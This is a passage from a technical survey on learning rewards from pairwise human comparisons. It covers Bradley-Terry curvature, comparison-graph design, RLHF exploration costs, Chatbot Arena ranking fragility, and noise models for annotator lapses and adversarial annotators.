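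The same flatness turns small errors in choice probabilities into large errors in rewards. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously* (2025) includes a lemma that puts a limit on this. If two gaps $z_1$ and $z_2$ both lie between $-R$ and $R$, then

$$|z_1-z_2|\ \le\ (3+e^R)\,|\sigma(z_1)-\sigma(z_2)|.$$

An error of 0.001 in the probability means an error of 0.004 in the gap when the gap is near zero, and about 0.15 when it is near 5.

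Proofs about learning from comparisons usually have to cover the worst case, so they use the smallest curvature possible for the allowed rewards. Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, write $\kappa$ for the inverse of this curvature. If rewards lie between $-S$ and $S$, gaps can reach $2S$ and $\kappa$ is about $e^{2S}$, which exceeds 22,000 at $S=5$. Several earlier guarantees that they survey are proportional to $\kappa$.

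### Which pairs to compare

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, worked out how accuracy depends on which pairs are compared. They assume that every reward lies between $-B$ and $B$, and that the response function is strongly log-concave for reward differences between $-2B$ and $2B$, as it is in the Bradley-Terry and Thurstone models. They then study the smallest worst-case expected squared error, summed over all the rewards, that any method can achieve.

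Without the limit $B$, the worst-case error is infinite no matter how many comparisons the designer collects. In $n$ comparisons, the better option wins every time with probability at least $1/2^n$. When that happens, the designer cannot tell the true rewards from the same rewards multiplied by a thousand or a million, so any estimate could be arbitrarily far off.

With the limit in place, the error depends on the comparison graph. For $m$ options and $n$ comparisons, the squared error of maximum likelihood is at most proportional to $m/(\lambda n)$. Here $\lambda$ is the smallest value that the average of $(v_i-v_j)^2$ over the comparisons can take, for directions $v$ of length 1 whose entries add up to zero. (It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of a matrix called the graph Laplacian.)

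If people compare every pair equally often, $\lambda=2/(m-1)$ and the error grows like $m^2/n$, which is the best possible rate. If they compare only neighbors in a chain, $\lambda$ shrinks like $1/m^3$, and the worst-case error grows at least like $m^3/n$ and at most like $m^4/n$. A slow upward drift in rewards along the chain changes each gap between neighbors only slightly, so it is hard to detect from the comparisons.

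For example, suppose ten options have equal rewards and the budget is 900 comparisons. In a chain, each of the nine neighboring pairs gets 100 comparisons, which add a curvature of 25, so the standard error of each neighboring gap is $1/\sqrt{25}=0.2$. The estimated gap between the two ends is the sum of nine such estimates and has a standard error of 0.6. If the designer spreads the 900 comparisons over all 45 pairs, each pair gets only 20, but every gap has a standard error of 0.2 because indirect comparisons through the other eight options add information. The total expected squared error over the ten rewards is 0.66 for the chain and 0.18 for the complete graph. With 100 options and enough comparisons, the chain's error would be about 34 times as large as the complete graph's.

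Equal rewards favor the complete graph, but when options are far apart, a chain can require far fewer comparisons than comparing them directly. Suppose A is 10 units better than Z. Measuring that gap directly with a standard error of 0.1 takes 2.2 million comparisons. If four other options lie between them at intervals of 2, the designer can measure the five neighboring gaps and add them up. Reaching the same standard error this way takes about 4,800 comparisons per gap, or 24,000 in total. The number of comparisons needed grows exponentially with the distance between the two options being compared, so a designer who can find intermediate options can avoid most of that growth.

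Shah and colleagues' upper and lower bounds match up to factors that they call constant but that depend on $B$. In the Bradley-Terry model with the usual noise scale, the parts of the bounds that involve $B$ differ by a factor of at least 54 when $B=1$ and more than 200,000 when $B=2.5$. The bounds therefore show how the error depends on the number of options and comparisons, but not how it depends on the range of the rewards.

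They also tested different comparison graphs with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. For each of three tasks (judging the areas of circles, people's ages and distances between cities), they randomly assigned each of 140 workers to one of five graphs. As predicted, the complete graph generally gave the smallest errors and the chain the largest.

Asking for numerical scores did not save effort in a separate experiment by Shah and colleagues, even though a comparison conveys at most one bit of information. In each of seven tasks, some workers made comparisons and others gave scores, which the researchers then converted into comparisons. The converted scores had a higher error rate than the direct comparisons in six of the tasks (17% against 6% for the circles), and scoring took longer in all seven.

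### Ranking takes fewer comparisons than measuring

If the designer only needs to know the order of the options, a large gap helps. At a gap of 10, a single comparison almost always gives the right order, even though measuring the gap would take millions.

Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026) study this easier goal in *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*. They accept a ranking if every pair it puts in the wrong order has a reward gap smaller than a tolerance $\varepsilon$. They assume that each option's noise is drawn independently from the same log-concave distribution, with mean zero and variance at most $V$. The designer must know $V$ but not the shape of the noise distribution.

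Their method for full rankings relies on a lower limit on how often people prefer the better option. If A's reward exceeds B's by $\varepsilon$, then

$$P(A\text{ over }B)\ \ge\ \frac12+\frac12\min\left(\frac23,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{6V}}\right).$$

This follows from the distribution of the difference between the two options' noises, which is symmetric around zero with variance at most $2V$. Because this distribution is log-concave, its density has a single peak. The probability of choosing A is one half plus the area under this density between 0 and $\varepsilon$. A single-peaked density with limited variance can't have most of its area far from the center. For small $\varepsilon$, the worst case is a flat density of height $1/(2\sqrt{6V})$, which gives an area of $\varepsilon/(2\sqrt{6V})$. For larger gaps, the area is always at least $1/3$. This is Gauss's inequality for single-peaked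 distributions. It requires less than log-concavity, so it also applies to Student t noise with finite variance, which is not log-concave.

In the Bradley-Terry model, each option's noise has variance $\pi^2/6$, so $\sqrt{6V} = \pi$. For a reward gap of 0.5, the formula guarantees that people choose the better option at least 58.0% of the time, and the true figure is 62.2%. Even at 58.0%, a majority vote over 237 independent comparisons picks the better option with at least 95% probability, by Hoeffding's inequality.

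Alovisetti and colleagues show that when people rank all the options each time, the number of rankings needed grows like $V/\varepsilon^2$, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the tolerance $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case when $\varepsilon$ is small compared with the noise. The range of the rewards doesn't appear in the formula.

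It comes back if people name only their favorite. The number of responses then grows like

$$\frac{V}{P_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $P_{\min}$ is the probability that the least popular option wins, and again no method can do better in the worst case. Suppose A has a reward of 5, B has 0.5 and C has 0, and the person follows the Plackett-Luce model. Every full ranking shows whether the person put B above C. But if the designer sees only the favorite, 98.2% of the responses are "A", which tell the designer nothing about B and C. The designer needs about 57 times as many responses to order B and C equally well. Since $P_{\min}$ can shrink exponentially as the rewards spread out, so can the usefulness of each response.

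Saha and Gopalan's earlier analysis seemed to show that the winner alone is enough to rank options without this penalty. Alovisetti and colleagues explain that the analysis measured mistakes by differences in $e^{r}$ instead of in the reward $r$. By that measure, two options with very low rewards are practically tied, so swapping them hardly counts as a mistake.

### Can training on human feedback avoid the exponential?

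Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's comparisons. In the online version, the model keeps writing new pairs of answers, people compare them, and the designer updates both the reward estimate and the model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* that, until recently, every known guarantee on the number of comparisons needed grew exponentially with the range of the rewards.

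They attribute the problem to the choice of answers to compare. Some methods compare an answer from the current model with one from the original model, which is usually worse. Suppose the original model almost always writes an answer worth 0, and two better answers are worth 8 and 10. Against the poor answer, the answer worth 8 loses about once in 3,000 comparisons and the answer worth 10 about once in 22,000, so the designer needs thousands of comparisons to learn which is better. If people compare the two good answers directly, the better one wins 88% of the time and a few dozen comparisons are enough.

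Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, used an example of this kind to prove that the methods themselves are weak, not just their analysis. If one answer in each comparison always comes from an original model that rarely gives good answers, then with probability at least 1/64, training can stay measurably short of the best policy for a number of rounds exponential in the reward range. They also found that a method that draws both answers from the current model can keep comparing two uncertain answers with each other and never try a better third answer for exponentially many rounds.

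Chen and colleagues propose a remedy that works like the chain of intermediate options between A and Z. Their algorithm, SE-POPO, trains a model that reliably beats the original, then uses the new model as the next opponent, and so on. Each stage improves the reward by at least a fixed amount, so the number of stages only needs to grow in proportion to the reward range $R$. The total number of comparisons then grows like $R^7$ instead of exponentially. The main proof assumes that choice probabilities are linear in known features, and an appendix extends it to more general models.

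A seventh power still grows quickly. Ignoring all other factors, $R^7$ doesn't fall below $e^R$ until $R$ is about 21, or below $e^{2R}$ until $R$ is about 7. The improvement in practice was also modest. In experiments that used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and a reward model in place of human judges, SE-POPO had a win rate of 73.3% on held-out prompts, compared with 73.0% and 72.4% for two existing methods.

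Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current model with one from the previous version. They prove a guarantee that is polynomial in all the parameters, but only for a setting with a fixed list of possible answers and no prompts.

Ben Yahmed and colleagues remove the exponential from the leading term of their guarantee, for very general classes of reward functions. Their algorithm chooses both options together, favoring pairs with high estimated rewards and an uncertain gap between them. As it learns, it increasingly compares near-best options with each other. The reward gaps between these options are close to zero, where the curvature is highest. But $\kappa$ still multiplies a lower-order term, so its effect can be large early on, before the algorithm has found the good options.

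Simpler methods sample from the current best guess without any bonus for exploring. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proved a guarantee for this approach, and *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) removed the guarantee's dependence on a measure of how complex the set of possible reward functions is. Both guarantees still contain a factor of $e^{2\eta}$, where $\eta$ is the weight that training puts on reward relative to staying close to the original model.

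All these remedies require the designer to choose what people compare next, which isn't possible with a fixed data set. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows that people's comparisons of whole sequences of actions give the same leading rate as numerical scores "up to preference model constants". Those constants could be large. If each of $H$ steps earns a reward between 0 and 1, the total rewards of two sequences can differ by as much as $H$, and the inverse of the smallest logistic slope is then about $e^H$.

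### Two votes out of 57,477

Even a large data set with plenty of curvature can give a fragile ranking if the top options are nearly tied. Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between the answers of two language models, ranks the models with a Bradley-Terry fit. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the ranking. Trying every set would take far too long, so they used a linear approximation to estimate how much each vote affects the gap between two models. They then removed the most influential votes and refitted the Bradley-Terry model to check that the order changed. The method can miss sets that would change the ranking, so rankings may be more fragile than it indicates.

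Removing two of the 57,477 votes in a data set moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, above GPT-4-0125-preview. It had lost those two votes to models ranked 43rd and 45th.

The Bradley-Terry formula shows why such votes matter most. A vote's influence on a model's estimated reward depends on the slope of that vote's log-likelihood. If a model has a 95% chance of winning, the slope has size 0.95 for a loss but only 0.05 for a win. Removing a vote shifts the estimated reward by roughly the size of its slope divided by the total curvature. Suppose a model has 5,000 votes with an average curvature of 0.2, which gives a total curvature of 1,000. Removing two upset losses then raises its estimated reward by about 0.002, while the standard error is about 0.03. If removing two votes can swap the leaders, the gap between them must have been far smaller than the margin of error, so the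 swap is better evidence that the two models were practically tied than that the estimated rewards are unstable.

Rankings from MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions, were much sturdier. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of its 3,355 human votes to change the top model. They suggest that the expert judges and better questions made the difference. But MT-bench compares only six models, and a wider gap between the top two could also explain it. Removing 17 of 109,892 NBA games changes the top team too, even though the results of games don't depend on votes, so narrow margins are probably a large part of why some rankings are so fragile.

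## What happens when people guess, slip or answer at random?

People press the wrong key, lose attention and guess. A plain Bradley-Terry fit treats these answers like any others, so it underestimates large reward gaps. The designer can correct for this by adding a rate of random errors to the assumed model, but the likelihood is then no longer log-concave and may have several peaks or none. Unlike any log-concave model, a model that allows for mistakes gives little weight to an answer that conflicts badly with the others.

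### A floor under every probability

Suppose a person compares two options as the Bradley-Terry model describes, but records the opposite answer with probability $\rho$, the flip rate. If $z$ is the reward gap in favor of the recorded choice, the probability of that answer is

$$P(z)=(1-\rho)\,\sigma(z)+\rho\,(1-\sigma(z))=\rho+(1-2\rho)\,\sigma(z).$$

This probability stays between $\rho$ and $1-\rho$. Lapses lead to the same formula. Someone who ignores the options and flips a coin on 10% of trials gives the wrong answer on half of those, so the random answerer from an earlier section corresponds to $\rho=0.05$.

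To find where $\ln P$ bends upward, let $a=\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$, which is negative when $\rho$ is below one half. The formula can then be rearranged as

$$\ln P(z)=\ln\rho+\ln\left(1+e^{z-a}\right)-\ln\left(1+e^{z}\right).$$

Write $s(x)=\sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))$ for the slope of the logistic curve, which is a symmetric hump centered on zero. Differentiating twice gives

$$\frac{d^2}{dz^2}\ln P(z)=s(z-a)-s(z).$$

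The first hump is centered on $a$ and bends the log-likelihood upward. The second is centered on zero and bends it downward. The first is larger wherever $z$ is closer to $a$ than to zero, so the log-likelihood of an answer is convex when

$$z<\tfrac12\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

The threshold is $-1.47$ for a flip rate of 5%, $-2.30$ for 1% and $-3.45$ for 0.1%, but any flip rate above zero leaves a region where log-concavity fails.

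Since the person may choose either option, the log-likelihood is concave for both answers only if the gap is at most 1.47 in size. At that gap, the person picks the better option 78% of the time. A designer who knows that all the compared options are this close can fit the flip model and keep the log-likelihood concave.

The two error rates can also differ. In a hearing test, a person might have to say which of two intervals contained a tone. They guess right half the time when they hear nothing, and answer wrongly for 2% of even the loudest tones. By the same algebra, the log-likelihood is concave for both right and wrong answers only when $z$ is between $-0.34$ and $1.61$.

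If the assumed flip rate is correct, the flip model removes the bias of the plain fit, but it needs more data because an upset may now be a flip. Estimating a gap of 2 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 1,500 comparisons at a flip rate of 5%, compared with 950 with no flips. For a gap of 5, the numbers are about 148,000 and 15,000.

### Guessing on multiple-choice tests

Psychologists met this problem in multiple-choice tests, where someone who doesn't know the answer can still guess it. The three-parameter logistic model adds a guessing rate $c$ to the two-parameter model, so that a person of ability $\theta$ answers correctly with probability

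$$P=c+(1-c)\,\sigma(z),\qquad z=a(\theta-b),$$

where $a$ is the item's discrimination, as before, and $b$ its difficulty. The earlier rearrangement works again with $\ln c$ in place of $\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$, so a correct answer has a convex log-likelihood where $z<\tfrac12\ln c$. With four answers to choose from and $c=0.25$, the threshold is $-0.69$. A wrong answer has probability $(1-c)(1-\sigma(z))$, which is always log-concave in ability.

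Samejima's condition for a single best estimate of ability therefore fails for correct answers, as she pointed out in a 1973 comment on this model. For example, suppose a student answers two hard multiple-choice questions correctly ($a=2$, $b=2$, $c=0.25$) but gets an easy open question wrong ($a=1$, $b=0$, with no chance of guessing). The likelihood has a peak of 0.049 at an ability of 2.3, falls to 0.030 at about 0.75, and then climbs toward 0.0625 as ability decreases without limit. The peak fits a strong student who slipped on the easy question, and the rise at low abilities fits a weak student who guessed both hard questions correctly.

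Even when a test has 20 or more items, the likelihood can have several maxima. The psychometrician Frederic Lord found no such cases in the applications he studied with tests of that length. But Yen, Burket and Sykes (1991), in *Nonunique Solutions to the Likelihood Equation for the Three-Parameter Logistic Model*, examined fourteen achievement tests with 20 to 50 items and found, for every test, a pattern of answers whose likelihood had several maxima. Among large groups of real examinees, the share with such patterns ranged from 0 to 3.1%, depending on the test. A program that climbs to the nearest peak could give some of these examinees a score far from the one with the highest likelihood.

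These calculations assume that the items' parameters are known. When they are unknown, the problem is worse than having several peaks. San Martín, González and Tuerlinckx (2014) proved in *On the Unidentifiability of the Fixed-Effects 3PL Model* that when each person's ability is treated as an unknown constant, the model's item parameters are not identifiable, so no method can estimate them consistently.

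### Six answers and two peaks

The same conflict can arise when a designer infers a reward. Suppose the designer wants the reward $\theta$ of a new option, and already knows one option worth 4 and another worth $-4$. The person compares the new option with each of these three times. All three answers to the first comparison put the new option above 4, and all three answers to the second put it below $-4$. Before seeing the answers, the designer believed that $\theta$ was normally distributed around zero with standard deviation 5. The log-posterior is then, up to a constant,

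$$3\ln P(\theta-4)+3\ln P(-4-\theta)-\frac{\theta^2}{50}.$$

With no flips, $P$ is the logistic curve, the function is concave, and its only peak is at $\theta=0$. This compromise contradicts all six answers, each of which has a probability of only 1.8% at $\theta=0$.

With a flip rate of 5%, the posterior has two peaks, at about 6.3 and $-6.3$. Each peak fits three of the answers if the other three were flips. The posterior density at either peak is about 440 times the density at zero, which is now the lowest point between them. The posterior average is still zero by symmetry, so a designer who reports it would report a value that is very unlikely under the model.

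A seventh answer that puts the new option above 4 breaks the tie, making the peak on the positive side about 18 times as high as the other. In the model without flips, the estimate moves only to 2.8, which contradicts all seven answers.

The flip model isn't obviously better here, though. If flips are independent and happen 5% of the time, three or more flips among six answers would occur in about one set in 450. So much conflict suggests that both models are wrong, perhaps because the answers came from two people with opposite tastes.

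### Infinite estimates and unknown flip rates

The flip model can also lack a finite best fit when the Bradley-Terry model has one. If A beats B in 96 of 100 comparisons, the Bradley-Terry estimate of the gap is $\ln 24$, about 3.2. With a flip rate of 5%, no gap can make A win more than 95% of the time, so the likelihood keeps rising as the gap goes to infinity.

Ford's condition requires some option in every group to beat some option outside it. It holds in this example because B won four times. But it guarantees a finite estimate only if the probability of a win approaches zero as the loser's reward rises far above the winner's. With flips, that probability never falls below $\rho$, so a few upsets no longer keep the estimated reward gap finite.

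In perception experiments, this problem can be hard to spot. Suppose the listener in the hearing test identifies the right interval for 5 of 10 faint tones and 9 of 10 loud ones. An ordinary logistic curve, rising from 0 to 1, passes through both results with a moderate slope. A curve that starts at 50%, the rate for pure guessing, approaches 50% for fainter tones but never reaches it. Making the curve steeper while keeping it at 90% for the loud tones always improves the fit, so the best-fitting slope is infinite, even though neither result is 0% or 100%.

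So far we have assumed that the designer knows the flip rate. The designer can't estimate it from comparisons of a single pair, since a 70% share of choices for A fits a gap of 0.85 with no flips, 0.96 with 5% flips and 1.61 with 20% flips. Comparisons of several linked pairs can help, because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. Suppose both of those smaller gaps are 1 and the flip rate is 5%. A designer who ignores flips infers a gap of 0.89 for each neighboring pair, which adds up to 1.77, but a gap of only 1.68 from direct comparisons of A and C. This mismatch is evidence of flips only if the response function is exactly logistic, because a slightly different curve could produce the same mismatch. Even then, the designer needs about 8,000 comparisons of each pair before the mismatch reaches two standard errors.

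A more dependable way to estimate the flip rate is to include some comparisons whose answer is so obvious that any error must be a lapse. If people get 50 of 1,000 such questions wrong, the flip rate is about 5%, with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. When the gaps are known, $P$ is linear in the flip rate $\rho$, so the log-likelihood is concave in $\rho$ and has no false peaks. This method assumes that people slip as often on hard questions as on obvious ones.

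Assuming the wrong flip rate can cause large errors, especially if the assumed rate is too high. When the true gap is 2 and the true flip rate is 5%, the plain fit gives 1.68, as before. A designer who assumes a 10% flip rate infers a gap of 2.56, and one who assumes 15% infers 4.55.

### Why a log-concave model can't ignore an answer

The slope of $\ln P(z)$ measures how strongly an answer pulls the estimated gap in its own direction. If $\ln P$ is concave, its slope never falls as $z$ decreases, so the pull never weakens as the answer conflicts more with the estimated rewards. The pull can weaken only if $\ln P$ curves upward somewhere.

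The table shows this pull for three models. A negative gap means the person chose the option with the lower estimated reward. For Thurstone's model, the gap is measured in standard deviations of the noise difference.

| Gap in favor of the chosen option | Thurstone | Bradley-Terry | Bradley-Terry with 5% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| $-1.47$ | 1.91 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
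| $-4$ | 4.23 | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| $-8$ | 8.12 | 1.00 | 0.006 |

In Thurstone's model, an answer's pull on the estimate grows without limit as the answer becomes less plausible, so one absurd answer can outweigh many sensible ones. In the Bradley-Terry model, the pull levels off at 1. When the model allows for flips, the pull is strongest at the threshold of $-1.47$, where the log-likelihood changes from concave to convex, and then falls towards zero.

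Statisticians have studied the same trade-off for measurements. In 1979 Anthony O'Hagan studied Bayesian analyses of a location parameter, the unknown center of a distribution of measurements. He asked when a measurement loses its influence on the analysis as it moves off to infinity. He found that this happens automatically if the noise distribution has thick enough tails, and never happens for other distributions.

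For example, suppose a quantity $\theta$ has a standard normal prior and the designer measures it once and gets $x=100$. With standard normal noise, the estimate is 50, halfway between the prior mean and the measurement. With Laplace noise, proportional to $e^{-|x-\theta|}$, the estimate is 1, and it would still be 1 if $x$ were a million. With Cauchy noise, the likelihood is only 2% higher at $\theta=1$ than at $\theta=0$, so the measurement has almost no effect.

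Concavity explains the first two cases. Let $g$ be the logarithm of the noise density. Moving $\theta$ from 0 to 1 changes the log-likelihood by $g(x-1)-g(x)$. If $g$ is concave, this difference never shrinks as $x$ grows, and it is positive once $x$ is far enough into the tail. Beyond that point, the measurement favors $\theta=1$ over $\theta=0$ by at least some fixed factor. Outliers can therefore be discounted only if $g$ is not concave, but that isn't sufficient. The average of two bell curves described earlier is not log-concave, yet its tails are normal and no measurement is ever disregarded.

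O'Hagan's results concern measurements that can be arbitrarily extreme. A choice between two options has only two possible values, though the reward of the chosen or rejected option can be arbitrarily extreme. O'Hagan and Pericchi (2012), in *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, review later extensions to models with many location parameters and with unknown scales. They conclude that the theory still falls well short of covering the models people use in practice.

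### Random flips and convex losses

A theorem from machine learning seems to imply that log-concave models can't handle flips at all. In *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, Long and Servedio (2009) studied boosting, which combines simple rules into a weighted vote. Their boosters choose the weights by minimizing the sum of a loss $\phi(z)$ over the examples, where $z$ is the margin by which the vote favors the recorded label. They call $\phi$ a convex potential if it is convex, never increases, has a continuous slope that is negative at zero, and approaches zero as $z$ grows. The Bradley-Terry loss, $\ln(1+e^{-z})$, meets these conditions, and *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) lists it among the losses the theorem covers.

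According to the theorem, for every convex potential and every flip rate between 0 and one half, there is a set of four examples with two features that some linear rule classifies perfectly. But when labels flip at random at that rate, the weights that minimize the booster's expected loss misclassify two of the four. Stopping the search early doesn't help. If the total size of the weights is limited, there is another data set that brings the error rate as close to one half as desired.

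Their construction carries over to preferences. Suppose a person cares only about how much flavor a dish has and always prefers the one with more, but 10% of the recorded answers are flips. The dishes also differ in color, and the designer fits a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of flavor and color. The comparisons are of these kinds:

| Share of comparisons | Lead in flavor of the better dish | Lead in color |
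|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 1 | 0 |
| One half | 0.03 | $-0.03$ |
| One quarter | 0.03 | 0.15 |

With unlimited data, the fitted weights are 2.6 for flavor and 6.1 for color. These weights give the worse dish in the middle row the higher reward, so the designer ranks the dishes wrongly in half of the comparisons.

This happens because a large weight on flavor would make the flips in the first row very unlikely under the model, which would sharply lower the likelihood. The fitted weight on flavor therefore stays low, and the weight on color accounts for the person's consistency in the near-ties. Color has the right sign in the last row and the wrong sign in the middle row, but the lead of 0.15 matters more than the two leads of $-0.03$. A flip model with the right rate would rank every pair correctly, although its weights would go to infinity.

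The penalty for a flipped answer depends on the loss function. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) points out that a mistaken label with a large negative margin $z$ incurs a penalty of about $-z$ under the logistic loss but $e^{-z}$ under AdaBoost, an early and popular boosting algorithm. At a margin of $-10$, the penalties are about 10 and 22,000. Under the flip model with a rate of 5%, the penalty for any one answer is at most $\ln 20$, about 3. The 2009 paper proposes a non-convex loss for this reason, and *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments that support BrownBoost, another non-convex boosting algorithm.

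Later papers often overstate the theorem. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022) collects examples, including the claim that every method based on a convex loss is "inherently ill-suited to random label noise". The theorem is a worst-case result that uses a data set dependent on the loss and the flip rate, and it requires a linear rule. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, extended the result and attributed the failure to linear separators rather than to the losses or the algorithms.

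The dishes example supports them. If the designer gives each of the three kinds of comparison its own gap, the same convex loss sets all three gaps to $\ln 9$, about 2.2, and puts every pair in the right order. Long and Servedio had made a similar point about why their theorem doesn't contradict earlier proofs that boosting works. A fully flexible rule can be equally unsure of every example, so no flip adds much more to the loss than another. The theorem is therefore a warning mainly for designers who use a few hand-picked features. A neural reward model is more flexible, but it can fit the flips if it is trained too long.

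### A correction that stays convex

If the flip rate is known, the designer can remove the bias without giving up convexity. Let $\ell(z)=\ln(1+e^{-z})$ be the Bradley-Terry loss. The idea is to find a corrected loss $\tilde\ell$ whose average over random flips equals the loss on the answer the person meant:

$$(1-\rho)\,\tilde\ell(z)+\rho\,\tilde\ell(-z)=\ell(z).$$

Combining this with the same equation for $-z$ gives

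$$\tilde\ell(z)=\frac{(1-\rho)\,\ell(z)-\rho\,\ell(-z)}{1-2\rho}.$$

Subtracting a convex function usually endangers convexity. But $\ell(-z)=\ell(z)+z$ for the logistic loss, so the formula reduces to

$$\tilde\ell(z)=\ell(z)-\frac{\rho}{1-2\rho}\,z.$$

The correction adds only a linear term to the Bradley-Terry loss, so the curvature is unchanged. For a single pair with unlimited data, the corrected loss gives the same gap as the flip model.

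However, the correction doesn't discount contradictory answers. At a flip rate of 5%, it slightly increases every answer's pull on the estimate, by 0.056. In the example with six conflicting answers, the added lines cancel, and the only peak stays at zero. The correction removes the bias that flips cause on average over many answers, but unlike the flip model, it doesn't estimate which particular answers are likely to be flips.

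The corrected loss also isn't the negative logarithm of any probability, since it falls below zero and keeps falling as $z$ grows. If A wins more than $1-\rho$ of its comparisons with B, the loss has no minimum. Long and Servedio's theorem doesn't apply to the corrected loss because the theorem requires a loss that levels off at zero. In the dish example, the corrected loss ranks every pair correctly given the right flip rate and unlimited data.

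### Using a few clean labels

A single flip rate is rarely realistic, because people disagree more about some answers than others. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates separate flip rates for each example, using yes-or-no judgments of single answers, such as likes, rather than comparisons. For example $x$, a true yes becomes a no at rate $\mu(x)$, and a true no becomes a yes at rate $\nu(x)$. Noisy labels alone generally can't determine these rates, so the method also uses a small set of labels that the designer trusts.

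First, a small network guesses both rates for every noisy example. The method then turns each noisy label $r$, which is 0 or 1, into an estimate of the true label,

$$\frac{r-\nu(x)}{1-\mu(x)-\nu(x)}.$$

With $\mu=0.2$ and $\nu=0.1$, a yes becomes 1.29 and a no becomes $-0.14$. Neither value is a possible label, but they have the right average. Next, the method measures how closely it can match the noisy examples and their estimated labels to the clean ones, based on the similarity of both texts and labels. It adjusts the guessed rates to make the match closer. Finally, it trains the reward model with a version of the corrected loss that allows different rates in each direction. With logistic loss, this version is also convex in the model's score, for the same reason.

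Pan and colleagues tested the method on three public data sets. They turned the ratings into yes-or-no labels, kept 5% of the training labels clean, and flipped some of the others at rates that depended on how a model trained on clean data scored each example. The table shows $R^2$ on clean test labels. This measure of fit is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always guessing the average.

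| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | $-0.187$ | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| One flip rate for all examples, corrected loss | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Separate rates, flip model | 0.232 | 0.444 | 0.735 |
| Separate rates, corrected loss | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Estimating separate rates made the largest difference on HelpSteer and PKU-SafeRLHF. The corrected loss also beat the flip model on all three data sets, even though both should lead to the same rewards given correct rates and unlimited data. Convexity might have helped, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect, because the reward model was a neural network, and fitting its weights isn't a convex problem with either loss.

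The better reward models also led to safer language models. When Pan and colleagues used them to train Qwen3-8B, its safety score on HarmBench was 0.794, compared with 0.665 without correction and 0.749 for the best rival method they tried. But the researchers added the flips themselves, in the form the correction assumes, so the results don't show that real annotators' mistakes follow this pattern. Pan and colleagues leave extending the correction to pairwise comparisons for future work.

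### Trusting, ignoring or inverting an annotator

When the designer knows who gave each answer, reliability can be estimated per person. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give annotator $k$ a trust weight $\alpha_k$ and set the probability that they prefer A to

$$\sigma\bigl(\alpha_k(r_A-r_B)\bigr).$$

A positive weight means that the annotator's answers agree with the shared rewards, a weight near zero means that they are uninformative, and a negative weight means that they are systematically reversed. An annotator who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, as long as the designer can tell them apart.

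The log-likelihood is concave in the rewards when the trust weights are fixed. It isn't jointly concave in the rewards and weights, because they multiply each other, as in the two-parameter test model. Reversing the sign of every reward and every weight leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so each best fit has a sign-reversed version that fits equally well.

The designer cannot determine from the comparisons alone which of the two fits is right. Hosseini and colleagues resolve this by assuming that reliable annotators outnumber adversarial ones. They start with equal trust in everyone and all reward gaps at zero, so the majority determines the direction of the first step. The method then increases the trust placed in annotators who agree with the estimated rewards and reduces it, eventually below zero, for those who oppose them.

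In simulations with three reliable annotators and one adversarial one, starting from zero gave the correct fit in all 200 runs, while starting from large random reward gaps did so in only 36%. With one reliable annotator and three adversarial ones, starting from zero gave the reversed rewards every time. Across all possible mixtures of ten annotators, starting from zero gave the correct fit about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered adversarial ones. The starting point can matter this much only because the problem has more than one peak.

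Hosseini and colleagues then trained simulated robots in a setting where one of four annotators was adversarial and no two annotators labeled the same pair. When the task was to sweep an object into a hole, their method succeeded about 85% of the time, compared with 100% for a robot trained on the true reward. The best of three rival methods succeeded roughly half as often as theirs, and the other two stayed near zero. The annotators in all these experiments were simulated, and two of the rivals were designed for scattered errors rather than consistent reversal.

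They also compared the trust weights with a separate flip rate for each annotator, which can represent reliable, random and adversarial annotators too. On a walking task with two reliable annotators, two random and one adversarial, the version with flip rates learned more slowly than the full method. Its score leveled off at about 850, compared with 950 for the full method, and dropped to about 700 near the end of training.

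A trust weight discounts all of a person's answers equally, so a rare slip by a trusted annotator still counts in full. A flip rate instead discounts individual answers that conflict with the rewards, whoever gave them. Trust weights are therefore a poor fit for someone who is usually careful but sometimes reverses an answer. In the simulations, annotators who reversed only some of their answers got weights near zero or slightly positive, so the method lost much of the information they provided.

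Hosseini and colleagues describe several related methods for language models. RAPL (2025) estimates how reliable each judgment is and weights it accordingly. RE-PO (2026) alternates between estimating how reliable each annotator is and how likely each label is to be correct. Without concavity, such alternating methods may stop at a fit that isn't the best.

A negative weight is justified only if all annotators are trying to report the same rewards. An annotator who consistently disagrees with the majority may want something else, and Hosseini and colleagues warn that inverting that annotator's answers could override a legitimate minority preference.

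## Can one reward function stand for people who disagree?

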